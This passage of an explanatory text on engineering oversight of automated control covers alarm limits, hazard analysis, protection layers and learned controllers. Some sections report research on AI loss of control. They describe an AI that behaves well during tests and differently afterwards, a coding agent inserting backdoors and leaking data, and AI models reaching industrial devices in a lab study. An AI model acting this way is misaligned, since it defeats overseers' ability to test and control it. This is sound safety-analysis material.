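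Two widely used documents now suggest limits on the number of alarms per operator. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. It describes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, also sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes, and gives two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over a long period. It defines more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes.

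These limits are rules of thumb, since one difficult alarm can occupy an operator for an hour. Engineers try to meet them by removing alarms that require no action and suppressing those that only follow from another. For example, if an operator stops a pump on purpose, the resulting low-flow alarm needs no response. But suppression can also hide a second fault that looks like a consequence of the first.

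### Approving every command

A common proposal for supervising autonomous software is to have a person approve each command. This works well for decisions that are slow, rare and easy to reverse. If a water company's optimiser proposes one pumping schedule a day, an engineer can spend an hour checking it and correct any mistake the next day. Approval is also worth the delay before a rare, irreversible action, such as emptying a reservoir, though a tired engineer shouldn't be the only safeguard.

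Requiring a person to approve every command fails for ordinary control. A person who takes 30 seconds over each command can approve 120 an hour. The four controllers on the water tank each adjust their valves once a minute, or 240 times an hour in total, so that tank alone would need two full-time approvers. Each approval would also delay the command by 30 seconds, so the valve would respond to an older reading.

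Approval can fail even when there is time for it. If one command in 10,000 is wrong, someone who checks 960 in an eight-hour shift will see a bad one about once every ten shifts. People struggle to keep looking carefully for something that almost never appears. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor the system, which they do badly, and to take over in a crisis, when they are out of practice.

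Designers also have to choose what a system does until a supervisor responds. In San Francisco, some cars waited at the junction for permission, and this precaution blocked the road. Smith has suggested that a car shouldn't count as highly automated if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

### Approving in advance

People can instead approve limits and fallback rules before the equipment runs. The water company might let its software choose any depth between 1 m and 3.5 m and change it by up to 0.2 m an hour. A person would have to approve anything beyond that, and if nobody replied within ten minutes, the controller would keep the old setpoint. The engineers can then discuss the numbers for a week and test them, rather than judge each command in 30 seconds.

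A robotaxi company could have its cars pull over after 60 seconds without an answer, and stop taking bookings automatically once the average wait passes two minutes. In the example, the two-minute threshold corresponds to a queue of twelve cars, which would form within the first minute of the blackout. Such a rule will sometimes halt the service unnecessarily, and hundreds of cars looking for a kerb at once would be another case of correlated actuation. It also depends on someone having foreseen the situation, which is why Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and his co-author want regulators to make companies rehearse different emergencies in simulations.

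People still have to set the limits, review the cases that came close to them and decide when to restart. With warning, they can also act early. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that five days after the November floods, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storm. After the blackout, Koopman asked what would happen in an earthquake. Nobody can suspend a service ahead of an earthquake, and the mobile network may fail along with the traffic lights, so each car would need a rule for getting out of the way without contacting anyone.

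## How do engineers find dangerous commands before a system runs?

People can approve limits and fallback rules in advance only for situations that someone has foreseen. Engineers search for such situations with hazard analysis, a family of structured methods for working out how a system could cause harm. They use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what happens if a part fails, and fault trees to find which combinations of events would cause a particular accident. They use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to work out what happens if a flow is larger, smaller or reversed, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify which commands would be unsafe and in what circumstances.

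### Fifty thousand batteries

A company might run 50,000 home batteries in one region from a cloud service. Each battery holds 10 kWh and can charge at up to 5 kW, so the fleet can draw up to 250 MW. The service reads the national electricity price and sends the batteries a command to charge when the price is low. A small controller in each battery checks the temperature and carries out the command.

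On a windy winter evening, the national electricity price falls to almost zero at 6 p.m., and the service commands every battery to charge at full power. But people in the region are cooking dinner and heating their homes, so the power line that supplies them has only 120 MW to spare. The batteries overload the line by 130 MW and it trips. An analysis that looks only for faulty parts would miss this problem, because the price was correct, the service followed its rule and every battery charged as commanded.

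### Parts, combinations and deviations

FMEA works from the bottom up. Engineers list the parts, write down how each could fail and what would follow, and score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. With illustrative scores from 1 to 5, part of the company's worksheet might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
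|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One home's internet link drops | That battery misses its commands | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| One battery's temperature sensor reads low | The battery may overheat and catch fire | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| The cloud server stops | The whole fleet misses its commands | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| The price feed freezes | The whole fleet charges at the wrong hours | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The worksheet's last two rows show that FMEA can find a fleet-wide problem if one shared part fails. But it has no row for the windy evening, because nothing failed. Examining each battery separately wouldn't reveal the danger either, since one battery charging at 6 p.m. adds a harmless 5 kW. An analyst could add a row for "charges when the line is full", but only after noticing the danger some other way. FMEA also considers only one cause at a time. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*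 (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general limitation.

Fault trees handle combinations. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. The engineer writes the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND where the accident needs all of them and OR where one is enough. Suppose the cloud service has a check that rejects implausible prices. A false price would then overload the line only if the feed reports one and the check misses it. If the feed reports a false low price on one evening in 1,000 and the check misses one in 100, both happen on one evening in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. (This assumes that the two failures are independent.)

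A correct low price passes the check, however. If the price is that low on 20 evenings a year, and the line is short of capacity on 30, and the two are unrelated, they coincide on

20 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6 evenings a year

A fault tree can include this combination, because its events don't have to be failures, and is a good way to calculate how often it will occur. But an engineer who asks at every branch what could have broken may miss the combination.

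HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A leader and a team of five or six specialists go through the design and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow. For the power flowing into a battery, "more" might mean 7 kW through a cable rated for 5 kW. "Reverse" might mean the battery feeding power into a street where technicians believe the supply is off.

A HAZOP team could well find the overload if it applied the guide word "more" to the regional line and asked what might cause the increase. But the line belongs to another company and may not be on the team's drawings. The team also looks for departures from what the designers intended, and the designers intended the batteries to charge when electricity was cheap, so the charging itself would not count as a departure.

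### STPA from losses to constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real incident in Washington State that had the same structure as the battery example. A car rental company fitted its cars with a conventional anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed when they disabled all the rental cars on board. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

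Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004 to find dangerous commands as well as broken parts. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it examines which commands controllers may give and what information they need.

The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes the people involved want to prevent. For the battery company, these include injuries, power cuts and damaged equipment.

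The analysts next identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, and it should be something the designers can influence. The company can control how much power its batteries draw, but not the wind or what people cook, so one hazard is "the fleet draws more than the regional line can spare". This describes the whole system and leaves out the cause so that the analysts don't settle on one too early.

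They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who receives which measurements. The company's staff are at the top, followed by the cloud service, the 50,000 battery controllers and the batteries. Commands run down the diagram and measurements run up. The service receives each battery's charge level and, from outside, the national price, but not the load on the regional line. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can reveal a gap like this.

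The fourth step is to find unsafe control actions. The analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, then invert each unsafe action to obtain a constraint:

| Type of unsafe action | Example for the "charge" command | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The service doesn't charge the batteries before a forecast storm, and homes lose their backup power | The service must fill the batteries before a forecast storm |
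| Given when harmful | The service tells the fleet to charge when the line can't carry the extra load | The service must not command an increase larger than the line's spare capacity |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The service starts one half of the fleet before the other half has stopped | The service must confirm that one half has stopped before it starts the other |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The service lets the fleet keep charging as the line fills up | The service must reduce charging before the spare capacity runs out |

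Each entry has to state the circumstances in which the command is dangerous, because designers would never include a command in the system that was always dangerous. For example, charging the whole fleet may be harmless at 3 a.m. and dangerous at 6 p.m.

The constraint on overloading the line can be turned into a number. If the company keeps a margin of 20 MW and every battery charges at the same power *p*, then

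50,000 × *p* ≤ 120 MW − 20 MW, so *p* ≤ 2 kW

Alternatively, 20,000 batteries could charge at the full 5 kW while the rest wait. No battery could enforce this limit alone, because the power it can draw depends on what all the others are doing. Under the limit, an empty battery takes five hours to fill at 2 kW instead of two hours at 5 kW, so some owners will miss part of the cheap period. The service also has to start charging at least five hours before a storm to meet the constraint on backup power.

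### Working out why it would happen

In the last step, engineers write causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Many of these involve the controller's process model, the assumptions about the plant that its commands depend on. The battery service's commands in effect depend on the assumption that the local line can deliver electricity when it is cheap. That is often true, but the price is national and doesn't reflect the limits of a local line.

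Giving the service a reading of the line's spare capacity would correct the assumption but create new scenarios. The reading might be 15 minutes old, and the spare capacity might have since fallen from 120 MW to 40 MW. A second company with a similar fleet might also see the same 120 MW. If each company keeps its 20 MW margin and adds 100 MW, they overload the line by 80 MW, although both obey the constraint as written.

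A safe command can also go wrong on its way to the batteries, for example if congestion delays an instruction to stop.

Each scenario leads to a more specific requirement. If a reading is old, the service should assume the line has no spare capacity. The grid operator should give each company its own share of the line's capacity instead of publishing one figure to everyone. Each charging command should include an end time, so that the batteries stop charging even if no further command arrives.

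### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so independent tests are stronger evidence, and their results are less consistent.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote.

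| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so its advantage per hour was small. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they show how much of the total output came from each method, not how many of the real dangers it found. A long list of minor requirements would also score better than a short list of vital ones. The students had little practice in safety analysis, and experienced engineers might be faster with any of the methods.

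Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA "deliver similar analysis results". They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically, and compared the results with an earlier study's STPA of the same system. Their FMEA included software that behaves incorrectly without breaking down, which makes it more like STPA. But this was a qualitative study of one system in one car, so it provides little evidence about dangers that only appear when thousands of devices act together.

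*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines what would happen if one of a system's functions were lost or went wrong. STPA seems worth using for software that coordinates many devices, but these studies are too small and too different from one another to show that it can replace the older methods. Engineers can also combine the methods. A guide from the German car industry association, VDA (2025), has separate sections on fault trees, HAZOP and STPA.

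### No probabilities, and no complete list

STPA does not estimate probabilities. This is a serious drawback for a company that has found 60 unsafe commands and can address only 20 this year, because it can rank them by the losses they lead to but not by how often they will occur.

Leveson and Thomas answer that STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, and that software doesn't fail at random as a worn bearing does. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so there is no failure rate to look up. They are right about the error, but it can still be possible to measure how often the conditions arise. The cheap evenings and busy evenings coincided 1.6 times a year, which is a good reason to fix that problem before one that needs a once-in-a-century storm. An engineer can use STPA to find the combination and a fault tree to estimate how often it happens.

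The results also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts must still identify the circumstances that make an action unsafe. If nobody on the team knows that regional lines fill up on winter evenings, the team will leave the most important entry out of the table.

The dangers engineers find depend on where they draw the system's boundary. An analysis of a single data centre in Virginia would have missed the danger to the grid, which appears only if the analysis includes the other data centres and the lines that supply them. To include these, the owner would have needed information from competitors and the utility, which no method of analysis can provide by itself.

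### When nobody can read the controller's model

STPA requires engineers to examine the process model of every controller, including learned ones. In conventional software, they can usually read the model in an optimiser's equations or in the constants of a PID formula, which Leveson and Thomas treat as assumptions about how the plant responds. In a neural network, any such assumptions are spread across many internal values, so engineers can't simply look them up. For example, a battery service trained on past data might have learned the rule that a low price means spare capacity, because the two occurred together in most of the data.

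Engineers can do some checks without looking inside the software. If the control structure shows that the service never receives the line's load, the service can at best guess the load from other clues, however well it was trained. Engineers can also use the table of unsafe commands, because it describes the plant rather than the software.

For the rest, engineers have to infer the model from how the controller behaves. They could hold the price constant in a simulation, reduce the line's spare capacity from 300 MW to zero and see whether the controller commands less charging. If the command stays at 250 MW, the controller isn't taking the line's spare capacity into account.

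A controller that passes this test at 6 p.m. might be relying on the clock because it has learned that lines are usually busy then. The tests therefore need to separate conditions that normally occur together, for example by simulating a full line at noon and an empty one at 6 p.m. When the company installs a new version of the model, it can keep the table but has to repeat the tests.

STPA has always included human operators, even though nobody can read their process models either. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give this as one reason to try the method on AI. They also warn that the comparison has limits, because AI may differ greatly from people in its speed and in how far it could scale up deception.

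### Uses on AI agents

Barrett and colleagues' framework, published in December 2025, is meant to help people who run systems containing AI identify how they might lose control of them. Its main product is a table of possible causes, which analysts use as prompts when they write causal scenarios. Many of the causes are mistakes in the human controller's understanding of the AI, such as overestimating what it can do or not realising that conditions have changed since it was trained. The framework also lists an AI that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards, and a control process that is too slow for the AI. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent when a person supervises a much faster machine.

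The framework's designers tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to apply, but did not compare it with other methods. They also say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every danger.

The framework covers a person controlling a process that contains AI. It doesn't yet cover automated AI controllers, such as a trained model that commands 50,000 batteries, or interactions between several AI agents, such as two companies' models competing for one line.

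*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement-learning policies, on the grounds that the usual steps assume components that engineers designed. Barrett and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and leak sensitive information. The study found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

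*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most capable AI models. It inverts a hazard to derive the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is much harder to check than a limit of 100 MW, because autonomy has no agreed unit and a model's capabilities may become clear only after some time in use. Later steps of an analysis can make such a constraint more specific.

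One advantage of physical equipment is that many of its constraints are already in units a meter can measure. The battery company could test its trained service on thousands of simulated evenings and still miss one that leads to dangerous commands. But it could also install a separate device that operates without price data, adds up the fleet's demand, and blocks any command that would take the increase above 100 MW.

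## Which barriers stop a dangerous command, and when do they fail?

The battery company's separate device can block a command regardless of why the service gave it. Most hazardous equipment has several barriers of this kind, and the water tank could have five. Suppose again that the tank's controller receives a setpoint of 30 m instead of 3.0 m and opens the inlet valve fully, so the water will reach the rim in five minutes.

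### Barriers from the tank outwards

The simplest barriers are mechanical. An overflow pipe just below the tank's rim carries surplus water to a drain without power, software or measurement. If the tank's floor measures 10 square metres and the water rises 0.2 m a minute, the pipe has to carry 2 cubic metres a minute. A relief valve does the same job for pressure, using a spring that holds it shut until the pressure forces it open. These devices fail when more comes in than their designers allowed for. If the water company installs a pump twice as strong and keeps the old pipe, the tank can still overflow. Whatever escapes also needs somewhere to go, and at Milford Haven the relief system released more liquid than the flare system could take.

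A rate limiter caps how fast a command can change. If a tank's level setpoint can rise by only 0.2 m an hour, the water takes five hours to reach the rim instead of five minutes, giving a person time to notice. But the limiter slows good commands as much as bad ones, so an operator who needs a full tank to fight a fire also has to wait. It also doesn't help if a valve has jammed open.

An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open. On the tank, a float switch at 3.5 m could cut power to the motor that opens the inlet valve, so that no command could open the valve above that level. But interlocks get in the way of repairs, and a technician who bypasses one may forget to restore it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models in a laboratory study by the consultancy Booz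 Allen reached fourteen devices through one gateway, but that a local setting blocked a remote motor start on one run.

A watchdog timer counts down from, say, two seconds and closes the valve if the controller doesn't restart the count before it reaches zero. It detects a controller that has stopped responding, as the pump controllers at Browns Ferry did, but not one that is working normally towards a setpoint of 30 m. It can also miss a frozen calculation if a different part of the program restarts the count.

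The most elaborate barrier is a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, small computer and actuator. The tank would need a second level sensor and a second inlet valve that the ordinary controller cannot operate. If that valve takes 90 seconds to close, the water rises by up to 0.3 m while it closes. With another 0.1 m for measurement error, the system has to trip at 3.6 m or lower. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reprints the 2003 guidance to the international standard IEC 61511, recommends choosing the trip point this way and setting it outside the normal operating range. The water company allows its software to fill the tank to 3.5 m, which leaves only 0.1 m between a full tank and a trip, so a faster valve would be worth buying.

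### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define grades for how reliable such a system must be. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, adapts it to process plants. The grade, called a safety integrity level (SIL), applies to a function such as "close the second inlet valve when the water reaches 3.6 m".

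| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These ranges apply to functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For SIL 1, the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limit as one dangerous failure in ten demands. For functions in frequent or constant use, the standards count dangerous failures per hour instead.

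A component sold as "SIL 3" doesn't make the whole function SIL 3. If the sensor fails 0.1% of the time, the computer 0.01% and the valve 2%, the function fails about 2.1% of the time, which is SIL 1. The valve is often the weak part because it may stand open for years and seize without anyone noticing.

The level therefore depends on testing. Suppose the valve seizes once in 100 years on average and a technician tests it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance of finding the valve stuck in an emergency is

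0.01 per year × 0.5 years = 0.5%

If the company tests the valve only during shutdowns every three years, the valve's probability of failing on demand is 1.5%, which alone lowers the safety function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

The standard doesn't allow claims of a failure rate below 0.001% for a single safety function, even if the rate calculated from random hardware faults is lower. This limit is based on the assumption that design errors and shared causes would account for most failures at that level. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests considering several independent systems of lower integrity instead of one at SIL 4.

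### Counting the layers

In layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by following one chain of events past each barrier. Suppose the tank's inlet valve jams open once in ten years. The ordinary control system has a second loop, with its own sensor and controller, that opens a large drain when the water is too high. This loop fails one time in ten. The safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred, so the tank overflows

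0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. A company with 500 such tanks should still expect one about every 20 years.

Now suppose that a single controller runs both the inlet valve and the drain, and that the event starts because this controller freezes with the valve open. The drain cannot open either, so the ordinary control layer fails every time:

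0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year

The tank now overflows once in 1,000 years. To get back to once in 10,000 years, the company would need either a safety system that fails one time in a thousand or another barrier that shares nothing with the controller, such as the overflow pipe.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an independent protection layer as one that can stop the accident regardless of what started it and of what the other layers do. In teaching slides from Purdue University, an ordinary control loop does not count as a protection layer if it relies on equipment from the loop that failed. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a flow controller causes the event, and a pressure controller counts as a barrier only if it is a separate unit with its own sensor and valve.

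Even an independent ordinary control layer can be credited with only about a tenfold reduction in risk unless it meets the full requirements for a safety system. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* says the standard allows at most two such credits in one scenario, and a control system with a standby computer doesn't count as redundant. A standby running the same program would also accept the setpoint of 30 m.

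The independence rule also applies to people. Britain's safety regulator doesn't count an operator as an independent layer if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, according to slides from HSE (2016). By the same reasoning, an optimiser's or trained model's check of its own commands doesn't count as an independent layer.

### Barriers that exist on paper

The LOPA calculation depends on accurate failure rates. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) complain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts at many companies pick these rates from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them. Two of the three helped devise LOPA.

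A relief valve usually has an isolation valve beside it, which technicians close during maintenance. If the isolation valve is left closed, it blocks the relief valve. Several companies found that their relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that the isolation valves were wrongly closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even with a tag certifying that they were open. If the relief valve fails 1% of the time and the isolation valve is wrongly closed 3% of the time, the barrier fails about 4% of the time. A committee writing industry guidelines therefore told sites with isolation valves to assume a 10% failure rate unless they could prove a lower one or had installed a more reliable safeguard, such as keys that prevent start-up while the path is blocked.

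Bridges and colleagues also say that the usual calculation for safety instrumented systems leaves out people who bypass the systems or miscalibrate several sensors in the same way. A function calculated to reach SIL 3 may reach only SIL 1 once installed. The valve figures may not be typical because the companies supplied them, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

On 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* recounts that investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent tanks from overfilling. A LOPA that assumed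 the switch worked would have given the depot credit for both the gauge and the switch.

### Failures with a shared cause

Adding a second channel (another sensor, computer and valve) seems an easy way to make a safety system more reliable. If each channel fails 1% of the time and the two are independent, both fail together

1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time

But suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same calibration mistake. Shared failures then occur 0.1% of the time, and each channel fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time:

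0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

That is roughly ten times worse than if the channels failed independently. A third identical channel would only reduce the figure to about 0.10%, because the shared failures would disable it too. Cutting the shared portion of failures from 10% to 1% would instead bring the figure for two channels down to about 0.02%.

Engineers call the shared portion β (beta), and a draft of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) included tables for estimating it. The estimate is largely a judgement because a plant may run for decades without a shared failure.

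The main remedy is diversity, which means building the channels differently so that one cause is less likely to disable both. For example, the tank could have a float as well as a pressure sensor at its base. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a software-based safety system that fails about 3 times in 10,000 demands. According to the text, it is incorrect to multiply the figures for two identical copies, which would give a joint failure rate of about once in 10 million demands. If 10% of failures are shared, both copies would fail together about 3 times in 100,000. Adding a simple system built from relays (electrically operated switches) is more feasible, according to the text, although that system fails almost 8 times in 1,000. In theory the mixed pair would fail together about twice in a million demands, though some shared causes would remain.

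Diversity makes maintenance harder, because technicians have to maintain two kinds of equipment and may make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Diversity can also be superficial. Two pressure sensors from different manufacturers may connect to the tank through the same kind of narrow pipe, so the same sludge can block both pipes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Diversity should be especially useful against software errors, because every copy of a program contains the same errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that the majority of the programs give. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

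Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its results with those of a trusted reference version.

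Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The results varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Another Virginia program failed 53 tests, and no Irvine program failed more than two of those. Diversity can therefore work very well or not at all, and it is hard to tell beforehand how well a given pair will work.

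Some shared mistakes came from the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not think the specification was to blame.

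Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students argued that better development practices could prevent such shared failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Separate versions may still be worth having, but the chance that they fail together shouldn't be estimated by multiplying their individual failure rates.

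Cost was a large obstacle for decades, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Programs from a single model could share even more mistakes than the students' programs did, because the students had different teachers.

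### The Boeing 737 MAX

In each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, conventional software repeatedly moved a control surface because of one bad measurement. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high.

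The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a false reading from just one could activate MCAS. The pilots could reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control column, but the software reset when they released the switches. If the sensor still read too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position, like the repeated instruction to open a valve by another 10%. If pilots reversed three-quarters of each movement, four rounds would leave the stabiliser out of place by one full movement. Eventually the elevator, the surface that the control column moves, could no longer compensate.

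The FAA (2020) allowed the aircraft to fly again after Boeing had made several changes:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and doesn't use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It activates once and cannot do so again until the measured angle has returned to a low value |
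| The movements could add up | MCAS stops at a point that leaves the pilots enough control through the elevator |
| A rare computer fault required a quick reaction from the pilots | The two flight control computers check each other and shut down erroneous stabiliser commands |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |

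Airlines also had to test both sensors and retrain their pilots. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody had noticed.

The regulator's most general change was to require that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The limit on stabiliser movement does much to meet this requirement, because it holds even if the sensors, the comparison and the pilots all fail at first.

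The FAA had certified the original design, so it was partly judging the consequences of its own decision, though it invited nine other aviation authorities to examine how the design had been approved. Software that compares two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. One regulator asked for further work on the sensors, and Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* describes new software to detect erroneous readings, which was still in development at the time. The regulator did not make that a condition for returning to service.

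### When stopping is dangerous

MCAS can switch off when the two sensors disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. They cannot fly without the wings or the elevator, so disabling either would be fatal. A design is fail-safe if a fault puts the equipment into a safe state, and fail-operational if its essential functions keep working after a fault.

Knight and Leveson mention a 1980s example of each kind of response. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. The Airbus A310 also had two programs, which controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings more lift at low speed. If their results differed, the slat and flap system disconnected, but backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land.

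A fail-operational system has to keep working for as long as the machine needs to reach a safe state. Suppose the main computer of a driverless car fails at 90 km/h in the lane beside the hard shoulder. If the car takes 5 seconds to change lanes and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after another 12.5 seconds. The backup therefore has to sense the road, steer and brake for 17.5 seconds and about 280 m. An aircraft over an ocean may need its backup for two hours or more.

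A power grid can't make itself safe by shutting down. Disconnecting is a safe state for a solar plant, but it can be dangerous for the grid, as the Iberian blackout showed. The grid as a whole therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps running after a fault, as the N-1 criterion requires, and the safe response for each machine depends on what the others will do.

Keeping a function working takes more equipment than stopping it. A disagreement between two channels is enough to trigger a shutdown. To keep running, the system must identify the faulty channel, so designers often use three and follow the majority. Voting also prevents many unnecessary shutdowns. If each of two channels raises a false alarm once in ten years and either can stop the plant, the plant stops needlessly about every five years. With three channels, a single false alarm doesn't stop it. After one channel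 fails, the remaining two can still detect another fault by disagreeing, but they can't identify which channel is wrong, so an aircraft should land or a plant should be repaired.

The channels also need separate power supplies, and more than one actuator if a single jammed motor would be fatal. Even then, voting doesn't protect against a fault that affects most of the channels at once. If each of three channels fails 1% of the time and 10% of those failures are shared by all three, a majority fails about 0.12% of the time, compared with 0.03% if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

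## How do learned controllers behave on physical equipment?

How often a plant's barriers have to act depends on its controller. Learned controllers have run cooling systems and part of a chemical plant for months with good reported results, though the companies involved supply most of the figures. Language-model agents have a much shorter record on real equipment. In simulated plants, language models have missed a faulty sensor and written control programs that broke safety rules.

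### How a trained policy chooses a command

Suppose the water company trains a reinforcement-learning policy to run its tank. Every five minutes, the policy receives the water depth, the demand and the electricity price. The policy is a neural network, which multiplies and adds these numbers in several layers to produce commands for the pump and the valve. This takes a fraction of a second, and the same readings usually give the same commands.

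Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the following total as large as possible on average:

*r*₀ + γ·*r*₁ + γ²·*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, damage a day (288 steps) later counts for 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 5.5% as much as the same damage now. Training may therefore produce a policy that causes slow harm in return for a small immediate saving.

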